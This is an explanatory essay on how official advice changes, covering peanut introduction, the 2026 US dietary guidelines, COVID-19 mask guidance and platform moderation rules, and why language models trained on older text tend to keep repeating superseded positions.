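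In 2017 an expert panel convened by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended that infants with severe eczema or an egg allergy start peanut foods at four to six months, usually after an allergy test. It recommended that infants with milder eczema start at around six months, and that the rest start whenever the family liked, once they were eating solid food. For infants with severe eczema and allergic parents, this reversed the 2000 advice. Infants with a confirmed peanut allergy should still avoid peanuts, and no edition of the advice recommends whole nuts for babies, who can choke on them.

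The evidence that the new advice has reduced allergies outside trials is much weaker than the trial's evidence that eating peanuts early prevents peanut allergy. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski et al., 2025) compared the medical records of young American children from before and after the change. Diagnosed peanut allergy fell from 0.79 to 0.45 percent, but the records did not include what the children had eaten. In Australia, Soriano and colleagues (2022) tested infants directly and found a fall from 3.1 to 2.6 percent, small enough to be due to chance, even though far more parents were giving their children peanuts in the first year.

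### The American guidelines of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the US government issued a new edition of the Dietary Guidelines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., presented it as the most significant reset of federal nutrition policy in American history and said it was "ending the war on saturated fats", according to Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026). But the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* keeps the old limit on saturated fat.

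| Subject | Previous edition | January 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | Less than 10 percent of calories | No more than 10 percent of calories |
| Sodium, from age 14 | Less than 2,300 mg a day | Less than 2,300 mg a day |
| Protein | About 0.8 g per kg of body weight | 1.2 to 1.6 g per kg of body weight |
| Dairy | Fat-free or low-fat | Full-fat |
| Cooking fat | Vegetable oils in place of butter | Olive oil first; butter or beef tallow as other options |
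| Added sugar | Less than 10 percent of calories; none before age 2 | At most 10 g per meal; none before age 10 |
| Alcohol | At most two drinks a day for men, one for women | Drink less, with no number |

The new edition also tells people to avoid highly processed food, and this advice was popular. Food Tank quotes praise from the president of the American Medical Association and from Dariush Mozaffarian, a nutrition researcher at Tufts University, who called it a ground-shaking change. Patient Care Online's *Updated Dietary Guidelines Emphasize Protein, Full-Fat Dairy, and Limits on Ultra-Processed Foods* (2026) reports that the two main American heart associations welcomed the emphasis on fruit, vegetables and whole grains but warned against the emphasis on protein and high-fat dairy.

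Nutrition researchers dispute the advice on fat most, because it seems to contradict itself. The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, from Harvard's school of public health, makes this criticism, and the arithmetic supports it. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves almost nothing for meat or cheese. Someone could follow both parts of the advice, but only by choosing foods very carefully.

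Critics also dispute the protein target in the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines. Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar who has written about federal dietary advice for decades, calls it unsubstantiated in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines* (2026). She considers "eat real food" and the limit on ultra-processed food excellent messages, but thinks the rest of the document undermines them.

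The other complaint is about procedure. The usual advisory committee spent two years on its report, published in December 2024. The government set much of it aside and issued a new review alongside the guidelines. *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, as the review is titled, faults the committee for framing its analysis through "a health equity lens". A former committee member, writing in The Independent's *I advised the government on new dietary guidelines. Here’s what they ignored*, objects that the new reviewers did not go through the usual vetting and worked without a public protocol. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, counts more than half of the committee's recommendations as rejected. The American Society for Nutrition backs the overall diet but shares the concern about process, according to ConsumerAffairs'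 *Nutrition group backs new dietary guidelines but is concerned about the process*.

PCRM sued in August 2026 to have the guidelines withdrawn, alleging that a "secret panel" with ties to the food industry had shaped them. Its president also thinks the guidelines are too strict about processed food, much of which is plant-based, so PCRM's objections only partly overlap with those of Nestle and the Harvard researchers.

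### Why the old wording survives

Old and new dietary positions overlap much more than the old and new American positions on whether homosexuality is in itself a disorder, which nobody in 1974 could consistently hold together. A person who eats 250 milligrams of cholesterol a day satisfies the advice of 1968 and arguably that of 2015. If a chatbot tells this person to eat little cholesterol, it could have learned either version. A reader can tell which only if the chatbot adds that federal guidelines set a limit of 300 milligrams.

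The old cholesterol limit also still appears in recent text. The 2015 committee had to state the limit in order to drop it, specialists still give numerical limits to some patients, and other countries kept their own. *Update of the Impact of Consumption of Whole Chicken Eggs*, a 2018 paper, cites a Brazilian guideline of 300 milligrams and then wrongly reports that the American guidelines for 2015 to 2020 kept the same limit. A language model trained on that paper would learn the old limit from a source published years after the change.

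Labels such as "current" also become outdated. In January 2025, *Egg Consumption* described the 2015–2020 guidelines as current, four years after a newer edition had replaced them. The error did little harm because the newer edition had no numerical limit on cholesterol either.

A model trained on the headlines of 2015, or on Kennedy's remark about saturated fat, might make the opposite mistake and report a reversal that is not in the published guidelines. Correcting a model's outdated position therefore requires the text of the new advice, including the parts that did not change.

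### How often medical advice changes

Estimates of how common reversals are in medicine range from about 10 to 40 percent, mostly because researchers count different things.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) gives the highest estimate of how often medical practices are reversed. It covers the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and identifies 363 articles that tested a practice doctors already used. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice turned out to be no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. Another 38 percent confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40 percent figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they have doubts about, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results.

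Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) searched three leading journals and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13 percent. Their total includes trials of new treatments, which cannot overturn an established practice. The much higher rate from Prasad and colleagues excludes new treatments. Adding the 981 articles they reviewed on new treatments lowers it to 11 percent.

Neither study counts official positions. Expert bodies may keep their advice when a trial contradicts what doctors do, and can change it without a new trial. Neuman and colleagues (2014) came closer by tracking 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines into the next edition. Eighty percent were kept, 9 percent were weakened or reversed, and 11 percent were omitted. Recommendations based on several randomised trials were kept more often than those based on expert opinion, which gives a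 reader or a model some basis for guessing which advice will last.

Reviews of the evidence change more often than that. Shojania and colleagues (2007) checked 100 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, for new findings important enough to require an update. Half needed one within five and a half years, and 7 percent already needed one when published. But a large change in a treatment's estimated benefit was enough to require an update, even if the treatment still worked.

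Vladika and colleagues cite earlier findings that the conclusions of 20 to 30 percent of Cochrane reviews change over time. In their own collection, the verdict had changed for a third of the updated questions, most often from "not enough information" to a definite answer. Under a strict definition, filling such a gap is not a reversal, and neither is the 2015 change in paediatric advice, when LEAP answered a question that paediatricians had left open since 2008.

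For a language model whose training ended some time ago, the most useful figure is how quickly recommendations go out of date. Martínez García and colleagues (2014) checked 113 recommendations from Spanish national guidelines against newer research and estimated that 92 percent were still valid after one year, 81 percent after three and 78 percent after four. The rest were out of date according to the newer research, though the bodies that issued them may not have noticed.

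## Mask guidance in the pandemic and the platform rules tied to it

Most of the Spanish recommendations were still valid after four years, but official advice on masks against COVID-19 changed at least six times in two years, the first time after only five weeks. During that time, YouTube and Facebook were removing posts that contradicted health authorities, so each change could leave the platforms enforcing advice that an authority had dropped.

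### What the authorities advised, and why

The most important authorities here are the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency; and the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Date | Body | Advice to healthy people | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | Surgeon General | Stop buying masks | They don't protect the public, and health workers need them |
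| 3 April 2020 | CDC | Wear a cloth covering where distancing is difficult | People without symptoms spread the virus |
| 5 June 2020 | WHO | Governments should encourage masks in certain settings where the virus is spreading | Spread without symptoms; distancing is often impossible |
| 1 December 2020 | WHO | Where the virus is spreading, wear a mask indoors at any distance unless ventilation is adequate | The virus can spread through the air indoors |
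| 13 May 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people can go without in most places | Vaccines protect them |
| 27 July 2021 | CDC | Vaccinated people should wear masks indoors again where transmission is high | The Delta variant |
| 25 February 2022 | CDC | Most people can go without indoors, except in counties at high risk | Less strain on hospitals |

Jerome Adams, the Surgeon General, wrote in one tweet that masks "are NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" and that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk, 10News reported. The first claim, about what masks do, is in tension with the second, about who should get them, because a mask that protects a nurse probably gives a shopper some protection too, even if the shopper wears it badly.

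The shortage continued after the CDC changed its advice. On 4 April, a day after recommending cloth coverings for the public, the CDC (2020) still reserved surgical masks and N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter at least 95 percent of test particles) for health workers. It had reversed its view that healthy people did not need to cover their faces, but had not changed its advice on medical masks.

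The CDC changed its advice because people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* said that many infected people had no symptoms and that others passed on the virus before they felt ill. AIHA's *CDC Recommends Use of Cloth Face Coverings During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) traces this to reports on outbreaks in Singapore, in a Seattle nursing home and on the Diamond Princess cruise ship. The old advice, that people with symptoms should wear masks, works only if infected people know they are infected. The purpose of the mask also changed. Adams had been writing about protecting the wearer, while the case for cloth coverings was mostly about source control, which means stopping the wearer from infecting others, so both could have been right.

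US Surgeon General Jerome Adams had changed his advice on masks by April 2020. His earlier remarks kept circulating in April and May, according to Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020), and people who saw them could easily think they were current.

The WHO took two months longer, holding until June that healthy people needed a mask only if they were looking after someone who might be infected. When it changed its position, in *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), it admitted that widespread use by healthy people was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". It based the new advice on studies of spread without symptoms, observational studies of masks, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance in many places. Even the evidence on transmission was limited. In one Chinese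 study it cited, 9 of 63 infected people without symptoms had infected someone else. The WHO also listed possible harms of masks, including a false sense of security, and recommended fabric masks for most people so that medical masks would go to those who needed them.

The WHO's position on airborne spread is the clearest case of a factual error. In March 2020 it published a "fact check" headed "COVID-19 is NOT airborne", which said that the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to hang in the air (WHO's *Coronavirus* (2020)). By June it accepted that airborne spread might occur during certain hospital procedures and called airborne spread in other settings an area of active research. In December, in *Mask use in the context of COVID-19* (2020), it accepted that the virus could also spread through the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, and mentioned restaurants, choir practices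 and fitness classes. Because a metre of distance is not enough if the virus hangs in the air, the WHO told people to wear masks indoors at any distance unless the ventilation was adequate. CIDRAP reports that Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, announced her departure in November 2022 and called the delay in acknowledging aerosols her biggest regret.

The CDC next changed its advice in May 2021, when it told fully vaccinated Americans that they largely did not need masks indoors, apart from a few settings such as public transport and prisons (*A Guide to the CDC's Updated Mask Recommendations*, 2021). Then Delta, a more infectious variant, spread across the country. The seven-day average of new cases rose from about 12,000 in late June to over 60,000 on 27 July, the day the CDC reversed the advice, HSToday reports. Rochelle Walensky, the agency's director, said it had relied partly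 on unpublished data. Outsiders could not fully check the reasoning at the time. Three days after the reversal, the CDC published some of the data, which showed that vaccinated people infected with Delta carried about as much virus as unvaccinated people did (Walensky, 2021, *Statement from CDC Director Rochelle P. Walensky, MD, MPH on Today's MMWR*).

In February 2022 the CDC started basing its mask advice largely on hospital admissions and bed use instead of case numbers and test results. Under the new measure, it no longer advised wearing masks indoors in the counties where most Americans lived.

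### What the trials found about masks

None of these changes came from a trial showing that masks work. In the most relevant trial before December 2020, run in Denmark in April and May of that year, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues randomly assigned 6,024 adults either to receive surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or to receive neither. Among the 4,862 who completed their month in the study, the infection rate was only slightly lower in the mask group (1.8 percent) than in the other group (2.1 percent).

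The WHO summarised the result of Bundgaard's Danish mask trial as "no difference", which is too strong. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 46 percent fewer infections to 23 percent more. Bundgaard's team designed the trial to detect a halving of the risk, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Fewer than half of the mask group reported wearing masks exactly as instructed. The trial measured only whether masks protected the wearer, at a time when few other Danes wore them, so it could not test whether masks keep infected people from spreading the virus.

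A trial in Bangladesh came closer to testing the policy itself. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied 342,183 adults in 600 villages. They gave out free masks in half of the villages, recruited local leaders to promote them and reminded people in the street to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent. The researchers took blood from people who reported COVID-like symptoms. In the mask villages, 0.68 percent of people had both symptoms and antibodies, compared with 0.76 percent in the other villages, a relative reduction of about 9 percent. The reduction was slightly larger with surgical masks, while cloth masks, which the authorities had recommended to most people, had no clear effect.

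The campaign persuaded only 29 more people in every hundred to wear a mask properly, so universal wearing might have had a larger effect. But Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and pointed out that the two groups had almost the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others. The rates differed mainly because staff, who knew which villages were receiving masks, had enrolled more people there. A difference in how they enrolled the two groups could by itself produce a gap of this size.

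In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues published a Cochrane review that pooled the trials on masks and other physical measures. For laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19, the risk with masks was 1.01 times the risk without them, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.42. That figure came from six trials, of which only the Danish one studied COVID-19. For illnesses that resembled influenza or COVID-19, a larger pool of trials put the risk with masks at 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09. The reviewers concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference.

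Jefferson told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Commentators shortened this to "masks don't work", and in March 2023 Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. She argued that the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that its results were inconclusive. Her case is stronger on the numbers, because an interval from 28 percent fewer infections to 42 percent more rules out very little. Jefferson's side is right that no trial has shown the large benefit many officials implied.

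Laboratory and observational studies appear to support masks more strongly. A study of Beijing households found 79 percent less transmission where everyone wore a mask before the first person fell ill, and a Thai study found 77 percent lower odds of infection in people who always wore one around a patient. The WHO cited both. But careful people probably differ from careless ones in other ways, and neither study could fully adjust for those differences.

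The evidence about the virus changed a great deal in 2020 and 2021, while the evidence about masks changed much less. In December 2020 the WHO strengthened its advice in the same document in which it described the evidence for masking healthy people as "limited and inconsistent". This is defensible because cloth masks are inexpensive, trials take months, and an agency that learns that people without symptoms spread a deadly virus may reasonably act before it has proof. Conditions also changed, including the supply of masks, the availability of vaccines and the strain on hospitals. A language model would be wrong to attribute the April 2020 change in guidance to a discovery that masks work, because scientists had made no such discovery.

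### How YouTube and Facebook wrote the advice into their rules

YouTube's 2020 policy banned COVID-19 content that posed a serious risk of egregious harm, including medical misinformation that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities, according to a report at the time by Media Matters, a progressive monitoring group. The general rule specified almost no medical claims itself, so what it banned depended on what the authorities were advising at the time. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN, "Anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations would be a violation" (Gigafact).

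Taken literally, that standard would have prohibited videos repeating the CDC's mask advice from 3 April to 5 June 2020, when the CDC was asking the American public to wear masks and the WHO was not. The requirement of serious harm presumably protected such videos. A scientist who correctly warned that spring that the virus spread through the air was also contradicting the WHO.

YouTube also listed particular claims. In May 2020 it tried to remove copies of *Plandemic*, a conspiracy video, because the video suggested that wearing a mask could make people ill. By December 2021 its policy covered claims that masks were dangerous or harmed people's health, according to *Google-Owned YouTube Threatens To Ban Users Who Question Mask Effectiveness* (2021), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist that criticized the policy. In April 2022 the list also included the claim that masks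 do nothing to stop people from catching or spreading the virus, according to TheBlaze's *YouTube will no longer punish accounts that question efficacy of face masks*. YouTube gave users a warning the first time they broke the rules and strikes after that, and it closed accounts that got three strikes within 90 days.

By 31 May 2022 both mask claims had disappeared from the list. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, credits the podcaster Tim Pool with publicising the change by posting screenshots of the old and new versions. Neither the CDC nor the WHO had announced that masks play no role, so YouTube had stopped enforcing a position that the authorities still held.

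Another edit matched the evidence more closely. Jaeger, in *YouTube edits COVID-19 misinformation policy, removes forbidden Covid claims*, found that YouTube once forbade users to say that vaccines do not reduce the risk of catching COVID-19. It later narrowed the ban to claims that vaccines do not reduce the risk of serious illness or death. YouTube also deleted the policy's whole section on social distancing.

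Facebook's policy was more careful at first. In March 2020 it removed false claims that could contribute to imminent physical harm, such as false cures, and updated its list of claims to remove using guidance from the WHO and other health authorities. It left theories about the virus's origin to outside fact-checkers because those theories did not directly cause physical harm (Clegg, 2020, *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps*). If a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook left it up but attached a warning and showed it to fewer people.

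On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", along with several false claims about vaccines. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, announced the change in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a post that he kept updating. Repeat offenders could lose their pages or accounts.

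The ban lasted 107 days. On 26 May Rosen wrote that Facebook would no longer remove the claim that people made the virus, because investigations into the virus's origin were still under way and the company had consulted health experts. No authority had concluded that the claim was true, but the question had become more open than the rule allowed. The WHO, which Facebook had consulted, had at least changed its tone about eight weeks earlier, when its director-general said on 30 March that all hypotheses remained on the table.

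Reports of the reversal were often unclear about what the ban covered. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described it as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory. But the text of Facebook's rule did not mention the possibility that a laboratory had leaked a virus it collected from bats and never altered. Moderators may have removed posts suggesting this anyway, and readers can use the rule's wording to tell whether a removal went beyond it.

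### Repeal, and the letter of September 2025

Most of these rules are now gone. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its COVID-19 misinformation rules in most countries in June 2023, a month after the WHO declared the global emergency over. YouTube dropped several of its rules in 2023 and retired the remaining standalone ones in 2024, according to CBS News.

YouTube's current *Medical misinformation policy* still bans seriously harmful content that contradicts local health authorities on specific conditions and substances. It includes a warning that "There may be a delay between new guidance and policy updates". It also allows exceptions for content that discusses the results of a particular medical study, which would cover a description of the Danish trial, provided the video does not aim to promote banned claims.

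On 23 September 2025 a lawyer for Alphabet, which owns YouTube, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee about the pandemic rules. The lawyer called the company's reliance on health authorities well-intentioned but said it "should never come at the expense of public debate" (Daily Caller News Foundation). The lawyer also accused senior Biden administration officials of "repeated and sustained outreach" about COVID-19 posts, some of which did not break YouTube's rules, according to WORLD's *YouTube complied with U.S. censors during COVID, Google says*. Alphabet offered creators whose accounts it had closed under the old rules a way to return to YouTube.

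The Washington Times (2025) reported that the administration had forced Alphabet to remove content. In the passage the article quotes, Alphabet makes a weaker claim, calling government attempts to dictate moderation "unacceptable and wrong" and saying that it consistently fought them.

Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the letter read like a coerced confession. The committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees, and Raskin (2025) quotes from those interviews and reports that none of the employees described coercion or undue pressure. One confirmed that YouTube had removed roughly 200,000 videos by October 2020, and another confirmed that it had added its vaccine rules that month, when Donald Trump was president. Raskin also pointed out that YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump within days of the letter.

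Raskin has a political interest in this, as did the Republicans who sought the letter. Officials may well have pressed the company without coercing it. But YouTube decided to defer to health authorities in 2020, before Biden took office, so his administration can't have been the source of that policy, though it may have influenced decisions about particular videos.

### Should a platform defer in an emergency?

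YouTube argued that to remove misinformation, a company needs "a clear set of facts to base our policies on", and for COVID-19 it relied on the consensus of international and local health bodies. Its reviewers are not epidemiologists, and they had to decide quickly about enormous numbers of videos. The realistic alternatives were to let executives judge the science or to leave up posts recommending bleach as a cure. Few people object to Facebook's removal of such posts.

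Deference also works at a scale that individual judgement can't match. In April 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 50 million pieces of content based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles (Rosen), or more than 6,000 pieces per article. The ratio is that high because software finds copies of a claim once someone has rated it, and it applies the rating to those copies even when the rating is wrong.

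The argument against deference is strongest for claims like the one that masks play no role. The WHO had good reasons to recommend masks on weak evidence, but those reasons did not establish that anyone who doubted masks was wrong about the facts. YouTube used this advice about what to do to judge which claims were true, and a user who overstated the Danish result could lose their account. The claim that masks cause brain damage is different because it is a factual claim with no evidence behind it.

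Deferring to a health agency also makes a platform's rules depend on who runs the agency. YouTube's current policy lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an example of content that contradicts health authorities. But an authority can change its page, as the CDC did on vaccines and autism in 2025. YouTube would then have to choose between its general rule and its example.

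Facebook's March 2020 rules handled most of this better than its later ones. Facebook removed claims that could get someone killed within days and left the rest up with a warning and a link. People could still see the disputed post, and if the official position changed, Facebook only had to remove the label. Keeping these rules would have left some harmful falsehoods about vaccines visible in 2021, which was a serious drawback.

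### What a written rule has and a trained model lacks

The text of Facebook's ban was public, the ban had a clear start date, and the company could repeal it, which Rosen did in one sentence. Critics could quote the exact words they objected to, and when YouTube quietly changed its mask rules, Pool could compare the two versions.

Suppose a developer had trained a language model in the spring of 2021 and it dismissed any suggestion that people made the virus. The model would have contained no written rule corresponding to Facebook's ban. It might have learned the dismissal from thousands of news articles, from fine-tuning on raters' judgements, or from both, and the developer might not have known which. Rosen's announcement of 26 May would not have changed the model's weights. Outsiders would have had to ask it the question in many wordings and infer its position from the answers, which might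 have varied with the wording.

A language model is trained on data up to a cutoff date. Its owner can withdraw it or train it further, but can't remove one thing it learned and leave everything else exactly as it was. OpenAI can amend its Model Spec in an afternoon, but a model trained on the old version retains that training until the company trains it again. New instructions may override some of it.

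The effects of a written rule can outlast its repeal. YouTube dropped its rules on mask claims in 2022, but Alphabet didn't make a general offer to let creators banned under its old COVID-19 rules return until more than three years later. YouTube also enforces its policies with both machine learning and human reviewers (YouTube). If a classifier was trained on videos that reviewers had removed under the mask rules, it could keep flagging similar videos after the repeal, just as a chatbot trained on old advice can keep repeating it. But YouTube would know which rule had ended and when, so its engineers could test the classifier on the claims that rule covered.

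## How a training snapshot fixes an old position

In their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that technology built on a language model can keep older, less inclusive views in circulation after society has moved on. They called this risk "value-lock".

Their main example was the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and updated articles on earlier ones. A model trained on the older Wikipedia would have learned about some of the same events without the newer framing. Newer text wouldn't help with movements the press had ignored, because there would be little text about them to learn from. Bender and colleagues also criticised the filters that developers use. One large collection of web text leaves out every page that contains any of about 400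 words, most of them about sex, and this removes some writing by and for gay and transgender people. If a filter like that had been run on the arguments of 1973, it might well have removed more of the activists' text than the psychiatrists'.

Part of the warning is out of date. Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up, but by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering models with training data from that spring. A recent cutoff still doesn't help if the old position appears more often than the new one in the training text. The term is also too narrow, because it covers only old positions that are less inclusive than their replacements. The old advice on choking was no less inclusive than the new, and if an official body adopted a less inclusive position, an outdated model would keep the more inclusive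 one.

### Why the most common statement tends to win

Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to whatever text comes next. Suppose that many training documents contain the same sentence about some piece of advice, and that the sentence ends with the old advice in A of them and with the new advice in B. If p is the probability that the model gives to the old ending, training drives down

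−A log p − B log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = A / (A + B). A model therefore does best by this measure when it gives each ending a probability equal to its share of the text, whatever its date. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the example of Britain's prime minister, who was Boris Johnson in text from 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from late 2022. A model trained on both may give the most frequent answer, or vary at random between answers of similar probability.

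Web text favours the old position for several reasons. Many pages are undated, so advice from 1995 and 2020 appears side by side in the training data with nothing to show which is newer. The old position has also had longer to get into textbooks, leaflets and exam answers. These copies stay online after the official page changes, and a crawl in 2026 collects them again along with everything new.

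The link between frequency and recall is well established. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through its training and found that, from early on, the model recalled frequent facts more reliably than rare ones in every language examined. This is a correlation, and frequent facts might be easier to recall for other reasons. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a controlled test in which researchers invented 50 pairs of people, wrote 4,000 sentences about them, and varied how often each person's facts appeared. In all nine training runs, the model's preference shifted towards the person whose facts appeared more often. But the shift was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so nobody can predict a model's answers from counts alone.

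There is also evidence that a model's answer depends on more than frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that each appeared once with the correct answer and once with a false one. The models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability, even though both were equally frequent. One explanation is that correct answers follow a common rule, which is easier to learn than many unrelated errors. When the researchers made the false answers follow a learnable pattern, much of the correct answer's advantage disappeared. This is less encouraging where advice has been superseded, because the old advice usually comes with a rationale and agrees with other advice from the same period, so a model can learn it as a system too.

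### 900 old documents and 300 new ones

In a made-up example, an agency reverses some dietary advice at the start of 2015, and a developer collects text until the end of 2024. The collection contains 900 documents that state the old advice and 300 that state the new. Of the 900, 780 date from before the change. The other 120 were written in the ten years after it by people who hadn't noticed the change, much as the 2018 egg paper still reported the old American cholesterol limit.

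Suppose a user asks what the advice is without mentioning a year. If the model has matched its training text, it gives the old advice a probability of 900/1,200, or 75 percent. If the software then picks an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, three users in four get the old advice. Developers often sharpen the probabilities first with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the old advice to 90 percent. If the software always picks the most probable answer, every user gets the old advice, although a quarter of the documents contradict it.

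Now suppose the user asks for the advice as of 2024. Naming the year should give more weight to documents written after the change, of which 300 state the new advice and 120 state the old. But the model can use the year only if the documents are dated. The middle row of the table assumes that half of the documents in each group are undated and that undated documents count towards every year.

| Question | Documents that count | Probability of the new advice |
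|---|---|---|
| No year given | 900 old, 300 new | 25% |
| Year given, half of the documents dated | 510 old, 300 new | 37% |
| Year given, all of the documents dated | 120 old, 300 new | 71% |

Naming the year helps in both cases, but in the middle row the old advice still wins.

The example also shows why documents with the old advice can still outnumber those with the new, even when the reversal came years before the cutoff. The old advice starts with a lead of 780 documents. Each year after the change adds 30 documents with the new advice and 12 with the old, which narrows the lead by 18, so the new advice would take about 43 years to catch up. The real figure would usually be lower, because people publish more text each year than they used to, but ten years can easily be too few.

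Real training differs from this count in ways that mostly help the new advice. A developer can repeat documents it trusts, and including each of the 300 new ones three times would produce a tie. An article reporting that the agency dropped its old advice in 2015 shows which position came later, and a model can learn that from far fewer than 900 examples. But such articles also have to state the old advice, which adds to its count.

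### How far knowledge lags behind the cutoff

Early research on outdated models tested them on text written after their training data ended. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on news and scientific abstracts from those two years. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the words that actually come next. The model with older data had 6 to 16 percent higher perplexity, depending on the collection, and the gap grew with each month after that model's cutoff.

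Making the model bigger didn't solve this, since a smaller model with more recent data could outperform one 60 percent larger. Predictions worsened most for names and numbers, and they worsened faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. The older model was also poor at predicting "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which reflect the kind of change that Bender and colleagues had in mind. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, not whether its answers are correct, and these tests covered only changes after the cutoff.

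In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues examined what models had learned from the years before their training cutoff. They introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured a model's perplexity on each month's versions. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

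RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, best matches Wikipedia as it stood in the middle of 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023, which web crawls had picked up from around the internet. Software meant to remove duplicates missed many copies that differed only in details such as citation numbers. The web data for another model, Falcon, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still included copies from other sites.

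Some models trained on the Pile did match their stated date. The compilers of this collection had deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When developers trained a model on a version of the Pile without duplicates, its effective cutoff moved earlier because the older copies from web crawls then had more influence. Repeating documents can therefore affect a model's effective cutoff as much as the date when collection stops.

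Models' answers show the same lag. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 20,000 questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. LLaMA 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. They scored 17 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers for 2022, and 56 when each was compared with the correct answer from whichever year fitted it best. That gap overstates what the model had learned, since a question with many past answers is easier to match by luck. But adding "as of year 2022" and five worked examples to the prompt raised the 2022 score to 27, so the model had learned some current answers that it didn't give by default.

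These questions were about facts in Wikipedia tables, and the models are old. The results may differ for official advice, because a body that reverses its position usually announces the change, whereas updating a table only adds a row.

A more thorough remedy is to put the date in the training text. Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues tried this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) by adding the date to the start of each text. This improved the model's recall of facts tied to particular dates and reduced the computation needed to update it with new material. The method requires a reliable date for every document, which developers often lack for web pages.

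*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines how a year in a question affects processing inside a model. The experiments blocked the flow of information from the year to other words at different depths of the network. In the early and middle layers, the year affects how the model represents the subject of the question. From the middle layers onwards, it affects the point in the text from which the model predicts its answer. The experiments used only questions on which the models already gave different answers for different years, so they show how a year can change an answer but provide little evidence about how often it fails to do so.

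A model's knowledge also thins out gradually before its cutoff. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books composed before 1840 and found that its predictions were already getting worse for events of the 1820s. The court chronicles covering that decade were not compiled until 1856. Official reversals have a similar but shorter delay. The announcement appears at once, but the textbooks and exam questions based on it take years.

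### How long users can get the old answer

Four dates determine how long a model can keep giving users a reversed position: when the official body changed its position, when the training data ended, when the developer released the model, and when the developer retired it. The table uses a hypothetical model with a training cutoff in January 2026, a release in July 2026 and retirement in July 2028, and assumes that the model answers without looking anything up.

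| Date of the official change | Why the model gives the old position | When users can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Old documents outnumber new ones | July 2026 to July 2028 (24 months) |
| April 2026 | The change came after the cutoff | July 2026 to July 2028 (24 months) |
| January 2027 | The change came after the release | January 2027 to July 2028 (18 months) |

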